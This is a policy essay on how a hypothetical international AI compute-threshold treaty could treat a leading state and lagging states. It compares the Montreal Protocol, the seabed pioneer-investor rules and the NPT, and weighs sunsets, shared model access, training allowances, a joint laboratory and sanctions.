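The Montreal Protocol of 1987 offered developing countries both extra time and money. It limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, chiefly the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) then common in refrigerators and spray cans. Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of these chemicals per person each year could meet each limit ten years late.

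The delay alone did not satisfy China and India, which also wanted help paying for new technology. In London in 1990, members agreed to create a fund, paid for by industrial countries, to cover the extra cost of complying. Its first three-year budget was $160 million, with another $80 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Countries that stayed out could not sell CFCs to members, which had banned imports of them from non-members in 1990.

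Developing countries share control of the fund. They hold seven of the fourteen seats on its executive committee, and a contested decision needs a majority of both the developing and the developed countries. The London changes also made developing countries' compliance depend on receiving money and technology. A developing country that has done what it can, but cannot comply because that help did not arrive, may notify the other members. They must consider the case at their next meeting and cannot start proceedings against the country before then.

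Under the Montreal Protocol, industrial countries ended nearly all CFC production by 1996, and developing countries did so by 2010. Every member of the United Nations had joined by 2009, and the protocol's fund for developing countries has received more than $4 billion. Scientists expect the ozone layer to recover over most of the world by about 2040.

During the delay, CFC use rose in some developing countries, but the ozone layer responds to total use, which fell sharply worldwide. AI may differ because one sufficiently dangerous model could do enormous harm even if few others exist. Chemical companies also had substitutes to sell, so countries could have refrigerators without CFCs, but State B wants parity itself, which has no substitute.

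Cheating was also easier to detect than a secret training run would be, because the banned chemicals could be measured in the atmosphere. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one of them, CFC-11, had been rising for several years. Air measurements later traced about half of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell again after China cracked down.

Negotiators of an AI treaty could still copy the link between help and compliance. If State A stopped paying, State C could suspend some of its duties while a committee with equal numbers of leading and lagging states considered the complaint. The suspension should cover reporting or fees but not the training threshold, because otherwise a budget dispute in State A could lead to new models above the threshold.

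### Early investors on the seabed

Negotiators on the law of the sea had to deal with an early lead as well as a delay. Parts of the deep seabed are covered with nodules containing nickel, copper, cobalt and manganese. By the time governments agreed in 1982 that these belonged to all mankind, a few countries and companies had spent years and large sums looking for the best sites.

Resolution II, which the conference adopted with the convention, protected these "pioneer investors". It named France, India, Japan, the Soviet Union and four groups of Western and Japanese companies. Each had to have spent at least $30 million by January 1, 1983, including a tenth of it on finding and surveying a site. Developing states had until January 1, 1985 to spend the same amount. In every case, the investor's government had to sign the convention.

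A registered investor got the exclusive right to explore up to 150,000 square kilometres and priority for a later mining contract. In return, it had to propose an area large enough for two mines and let an international commission reserve half of it for developing countries and the future seabed authority. The investor could not know which half it would keep, so it had a reason to make the halves equally good. It also had to pay fees, train people from developing countries, explore the reserved site on request at the commission's expense, and give back half of its own area within eight years.

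India registered first, in August 1987, and France, Japan and the Soviet Union followed that December. The commission had relaxed the date for developing states in 1986, and China and South Korea registered in the 1990s. An eastern European group that included Cuba brought the total to seven.

The terms failed to win over the most important holdout, the United States, which objected to the convention's mining rules and never joined. None of the four company groups registered. To bring in the industrial countries, governments rewrote the mining rules in 1994, dropping the compulsory transfer of technology. They also promised terms as good as the pioneers' to the companies that had stayed out, which therefore lost very little by not registering.

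The later date was easy for everyone to accept because nobody had started commercial mining, and nobody had by 2025 either. An AI model, by contrast, is useful immediately. Still, the resolution suggests that the leader should earn its exemption. State A could pay annual fees, train State C's engineers in safety testing and set aside part of its computing capacity for others. Instead of a choice between two mining sites, it could offer State C a choice between equally large blocks of computing time, which would keep State A from handing over the slowest chips.

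### Ending the leader's exemption

A sunset is the only one of these concessions that reduces the number of large models. It would also help to meet a Chinese condition. In early September 2026, China's state broadcaster published a post that observers widely took as setting terms for talks, according to the Center for American Progress. The broadcaster demanded that the United States first prove that any rules were equally effective against its own companies. That would be hard to prove under a treaty that permanently exempted the strongest American models.

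The value of a sunset to State B depends on its date. If training becomes three times as efficient each year, a new model trained at the threshold would match State A's present one in mid-2031. A sunset in 2035 would then give State B almost nothing beyond protection against further improvements to State A's old model. If the treaty also stops research into training methods, the same sunset could be State B's only way to reach parity.

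State A gives up its exempt model only after State B has spent years below the threshold. The treaty could make the exemption expire unless most lagging states vote to renew it, so that State A can't prolong it by blocking a decision. It could also give State B the right to train one model as capable as State A's if State A keeps its model after the exemption expires. That gives State A a reason to keep its promise, although State B would need up to a year to use the right. Releasing State B from the whole treaty would also punish State A, but it would destroy the safety benefit.

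Staged retirement reduces the problem, since State B could match each stage with a step of its own, such as allowing inspectors into another group of data centres. Neither state would then have to trust the other for more than one stage at a time. A hidden copy of the weights would still be possible at every stage.

### What the Non-Proliferation Treaty promised

States without nuclear weapons accepted the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's 1967 cutoff in exchange for two promises. Article IV recognises every member's right to peaceful nuclear energy and commits members to exchanging equipment and knowledge for it. Article VI commits all members to negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race and on nuclear disarmament, but sets no deadline.

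The nuclear powers can cite some results. The number of nuclear warheads worldwide fell from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to about 12,000 in 2025, mostly because the United States and Russia dismantled old ones. Many countries have built nuclear power stations with foreign help. But all five recognised nuclear powers still have nuclear weapons, and New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic warheads, expired in February 2026.

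In 2025 the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of about 120 mostly developing countries, acknowledged some progress on stopping the spread of nuclear weapons but said that the nuclear powers' step-by-step approach to disarmament had failed, and asked for a timetable. At the 2026 review conference, it said in one statement that efforts against proliferation must run parallel with disarmament (Non-Aligned Movement, 2026), and in another it insisted on its members' right to peaceful nuclear technology "without discrimination" (Non-Aligned Movement, 2026). Countries that sell nuclear technology restrict exports of enrichment and reprocessing equipment because it can also be used to make bomb material.

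The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, shares part of the complaint, calling it "simply wrong" for the nuclear powers to assume that others would keep their promises regardless (IPS, 2026). *The NPT Review Conference Must Address the Disarmament Deficit*, an Arms Control Association statement for the 2026 conference, blames inaction and disregard for international norms by some nuclear-armed members.

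Non-nuclear states once had more leverage because they could threaten to let the Non-Proliferation Treaty lapse. The treaty originally ran for 25 years, after which its members had to decide whether to extend it. The fourth review conference, in 1990, ended without a final declaration because members disagreed over disarmament, a test ban and security guarantees, according to *NPT Review Conference 2026*, from the Indian defence institute MP-IDSA. In 1995 the members nevertheless extended the treaty indefinitely, so non-nuclear states can no longer make that threat. In return, the nuclear powers promised to complete a test ban treaty and make progress on disarmament. They completed the test ban in 1996, but it has never entered into force.

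The latest review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) ended on May 22, 2026, after four weeks. According to the United Nations' *Eleventh NPT Review Conference* (2026), the treaty has 191 members, and the conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, prepared four drafts of a final document. He did not put the last draft to a decision because there was no consensus. In the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026), Viet calls a third failure in a row "disastrous for this regime".

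The main obstacle to agreement at the 2026 NPT review conference was a sentence about Iran that the United States insisted on keeping, so broken disarmament promises do not fully explain the failure. Russia had blocked agreement in 2022 over references to a Ukrainian nuclear power station that it occupied, and the United States had done so in 2015 over a proposed conference on the Middle East. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, concludes that review conferences should not focus on such regional issues. However, Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist six months on*, finds that divisions over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses remained in November.

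In 2017, 122 non-nuclear states voted for a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons outright, which is better evidence of how they judge the bargain. No nuclear-armed state has joined that treaty. But only North Korea has announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, since most members still gain from having fewer nuclear-armed neighbours.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has lasted for decades although its leading members have delivered only part of what they promised. This history might reassure State A, but it will probably lead State B to demand dates and penalties that the treaty's Article VI lacks. State C might accept a treaty that expires after ten years unless the lagging states agree to renew it. Those states would then keep the kind of leverage that non-nuclear states gave up in 1995, when they agreed to extend the Non-Proliferation Treaty indefinitely.

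### Access to the leader's model

Shared access would help State C more than State B. State C wants better medicine, software and public services, and State A's model can provide them without anyone training another model. State B is unlikely to plan its defence around a service run by State A, its rival.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a 2025 paper, describes a scenario in which the United States has about 80 per cent of the world's AI chips and a system that can do almost any remote job. China threatens war unless American development slows down, and the two governments agree on monitoring that applies mainly to the United States. China might also receive the previous generation of models or a share of the economic gains. Offering an older model would be less risky for the leading state, but it would leave the ranking of states unchanged.

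The MIRI Technical Governance Team instead proposes supervised access to computing clusters for socially beneficial uses. State C could then run models of its choice, but it would still depend on whoever controlled the clusters.

A government can withdraw access quickly, as the American export controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models showed in June 2026. *Anthropic, China and why Pax Silica architect thinks the US can keep its lead* (Seth, 2026) reports that Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, defended the brief curbs on foreign access as a way to keep infrastructure safe. The curbs may have been necessary. A treaty has to let a government switch off a model that turns out to be dangerous, but the same exception lets it switch the model off during a quarrel.

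A neutral panel could decide whether an interruption was justified, and State A could owe compensation if it was not. State A could also place a sealed copy of the weights, which neither state could open alone, in a data centre in State C. State C would then keep its service if State A cut the connection, but every extra site creates another opportunity for theft.

State B could offer State C more reliable access by publishing the weights of its own 10^26 FLOP model, because nobody can take back downloaded weights. For the same reason, publishing the weights is the worst form of shared access for safety.

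### State C chooses between a training right and access

Suppose State A lets State C choose between training one model with 10^26 FLOP in January 2031 and receiving a guaranteed 5 per cent of the capacity that runs State A's model.

The training run would take 12,000 H100s about a hundred days and cost $56 million in chip rental. Experiments, staff and failed attempts could raise the total to several hundred million dollars. State C would use a fifth of the computation that State A used to train its model, but with newer methods, since State A finished its model at the end of 2027. The table assumes that training becomes three times as efficient each year until research stops. Its second column gives the computation needed to produce an equally good model with the methods of late 2027.

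| State C's situation in January 2031 | Equivalent computation (FLOP) | Ratio to State A's model |
|---|---|---|
| Research continues, and C has the best methods | 2.7×10^27 | 5.4 |
| Research continues, and C's methods are two years old | 3×10^26 | 0.6 |
| Research stopped at signature in July 2029, and C has the best methods | 5.7×10^26 | 1.1 |
| Research stopped at signature, and C's methods are two years behind | 6.3×10^25 | 0.13 |

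State C could therefore use the same right to train a model well ahead of State A's old one or far behind it. If State C had the best methods and research continued, it could match State A's model in January 2031 with 1.9×10^25 FLOP, less than twice the threshold. With methods two years old, it would need 1.7×10^26 FLOP. An allowance meant only to let State C catch up should shrink every year until State C uses it.

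The alternative gives State C the use of 2,500 of State A's 50,000 chips. These could run 2,500 agents continuously, or produce nearly four trillion tokens a year. They would cost State A about $44 million a year at rental prices. State C could start on the first day without finding engineers or building a data centre. If the contract allowed distillation, State C could also use the service to generate the 5.5 trillion tokens of training data for a new model below the threshold in about seventeen months.

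Which offer is better depends largely on how reliable access is. Suppose State C values its own model at 20 a year after costs and access to State A's better one at 30, and either would be useful for five years. Over that period, its own model is worth 100, and access is worth 150 if State A never interrupts it. A 10 per cent chance each year that State A ends access permanently lowers the expected value of access to 123. A 20 per cent chance lowers it to 101, which makes the two offers about equal.

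These values are invented, and they probably make access look better than it is. State A is most likely to cut off access during a crisis, when State C may need it most. A country that mainly wants better hospitals might accept that risk, but one with a hostile neighbour allied to State A might not.

State A could combine the offers by giving State C access now and a right to train that takes effect only if State A interrupts the service for more than, say, sixty days without the panel's approval. As long as State A keeps its promise, nobody trains a new model. For its threat to train to be believable, State C would have to keep 12,000 chips available or hold a contract for them with another supplier. State C would have no replacement for at least five months after an interruption began.

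### A jointly run model

States could also train one model above the threshold together, in a joint laboratory, and ban everyone else from doing so. Scholefield and colleagues describe several treaty proposals that include such a laboratory. Tolga Bilge's proposal would have a joint laboratory build models above 10^23 FLOP and would ban all training above 2.5×10^25 FLOP. Another would have a multinational consortium do all training above 10^24 FLOP.

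Bilge's upper limit is only a quarter of the computation used to train State B's existing model, so the laboratory would offer State B little. To attract State B, the joint model would have to be about as good as State A's. Renting the chips to train it with 5×10^26 FLOP would cost $280 million, which several governments could easily share. State A would sacrifice more by teaching its methods to engineers from rival countries, who could take that knowledge home if the treaty collapsed.

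One closely supervised model is safer than a separate allowance for every lagging state, provided it replaces those allowances. But if it is more capable than any existing model, it advances the frontier that the treaty was meant to freeze.

The partners would also have to agree on where to keep the weights, because the host country could seize them. Splitting the decryption keys between State A, State B and a neutral country would help, but would not protect weights already loaded on the host's chips. State C needs a vote as well as access, but it might not qualify for a seat on the MIRI draft's governing council. Scher and colleagues would let other states with significant power or leverage join the United States and China on the council, but want to keep it small so that it can act quickly.

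The 1982 law of the sea convention is a discouraging example. It provided for an international company, the Enterprise, to mine the reserved sites on behalf of all countries, but the Enterprise has never mined anything.

### More models above a line drawn for safety

The main objection to helping lagging states catch up is that the threshold exists to prevent large models. If twenty countries in State C's position each trained one with 10^26 FLOP, they would add about a quarter to the 81 such models in Kumar and Manning's median forecast for the end of 2028. Each would be another model to steal, misuse or lose control of. Because they would be trained with the methods of 2031, many could also be more capable than any model trained before the cutoff. Scher and colleagues argue for a low threshold because nobody knows how much training is dangerous, and that argument applies to these models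 too.

The case for restricting State C's model does not depend on that model being uniquely dangerous. Even if the treaty already allows a larger and more dangerous model in State A, an additional model can add to the danger. Allowing State C's model for the sake of fairness would not make it safer.

A better reply is that a strict treaty prevents nothing if State B refuses to sign. Let D be the danger a treaty removes without allowances, and x the danger that the allowances add back. Suppose they raise the chance that a treaty succeeds from p to p′. They reduce the expected danger if

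p′ × (D − x) > p × D,

or in other words if x/D is less than (p′ − p)/p′. If allowances raise the chance of a treaty from 30 to 50 per cent, they are worthwhile as long as they cancel less than 40 per cent of its benefit. If they raise it only from 45 to 50 per cent, the limit is 10 per cent.

There is usually a stronger case for giving an allowance to State B, whose refusal would probably end the talks, than to twenty small states that the treaty could survive without. This is uncomfortable because it rewards the country most able to disrupt the talks. A group of small states could share one allowance, which would limit the number of new models and let members check on one another.

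The objection is also much weaker against a sunset, well-guarded access or payment, since none of these requires another large training run. Negotiators could try them first and reserve allowances for a state that will accept nothing else. They could also stop an allowed run if tests of its checkpoints showed abilities beyond those of existing models. Such tests are unreliable, but they would detect a model whose abilities were clearly greater.

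### Pressure instead of concessions

Goldstein and Salib's subtitle, "Trade Throttling for Pacing", suggests that they would put more weight on the threat of throttling. If the threat succeeds, nobody trains a new model and State A gives up nothing it wants to keep.

The MIRI Technical Governance Team would pressure any country that stayed out with import bans on its AI services, denial of advanced chips, sanctions and visa bans. Its case is strongest if the United States and China have both already signed, because they and their allies control nearly every step in making advanced chips, and a country that stayed out could not replace the chips it was denied. The team cites North Korea as an example of how the world punishes a country that builds forbidden technology. But North Korea still has its nuclear weapons, so even severe sanctions can fail.

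China is much harder to bring in with the same methods. China learned from its earlier trade negotiations with Washington, according to ChinaFile's *Chips and Soybeans*. It has reduced its dependence on the American market and has shown that it will withhold critical minerals and magnets. In the autumn of 2025, the two governments suspended some of their newest export restrictions after China threatened wider controls on rare earths.

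Threatening to withhold chips may put less pressure on China than it seems. The National Interest's *Washington's Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China's Growing Strength* (2025) argues that fear of disrupted trade has changed American policy, and that Washington agreed to sell China advanced chips that Beijing did not want. Parrack's estimate of a ninefold American advantage in computing power suggests that China still has reason to want more chips, but Beijing may prefer to accept a shortage while it builds its own chip industry.

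Washington must also convince Beijing that it will carry out its threat to tighten controls, and that it will withdraw the threat after a deal. Perry World House's *A Strategy of Extraction* describes the administration's technology policy as erratic and driven by individual deals. On December 2, 2026, Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* still described American policy on controls as undecided between bargaining with China and strict enforcement, with something in between the most likely outcome. A government that sells exemptions from its controls cannot easily threaten to tighten them for safety reasons.

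Pressure could even speed up the race. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that China does not obviously behave, at least in public, as if it were trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, but warns that China may feel compelled to try if the idea of a race takes hold. Beijing has already reacted badly to the mixture of safety and chip controls in Amodei's September essay (Stan 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*).

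Pressure could still work. Existing chip controls probably slow China down, which gives Washington something to trade. Washington could relax the controls in steps as China accepted inspections and stopped large training runs, and restore them if China broke these commitments. China would receive part of the benefit early instead of waiting years for a sunset. But the additional chips would leave China better placed to resume training if the treaty collapsed, so inspectors would have to monitor the chips from the day they arrived.
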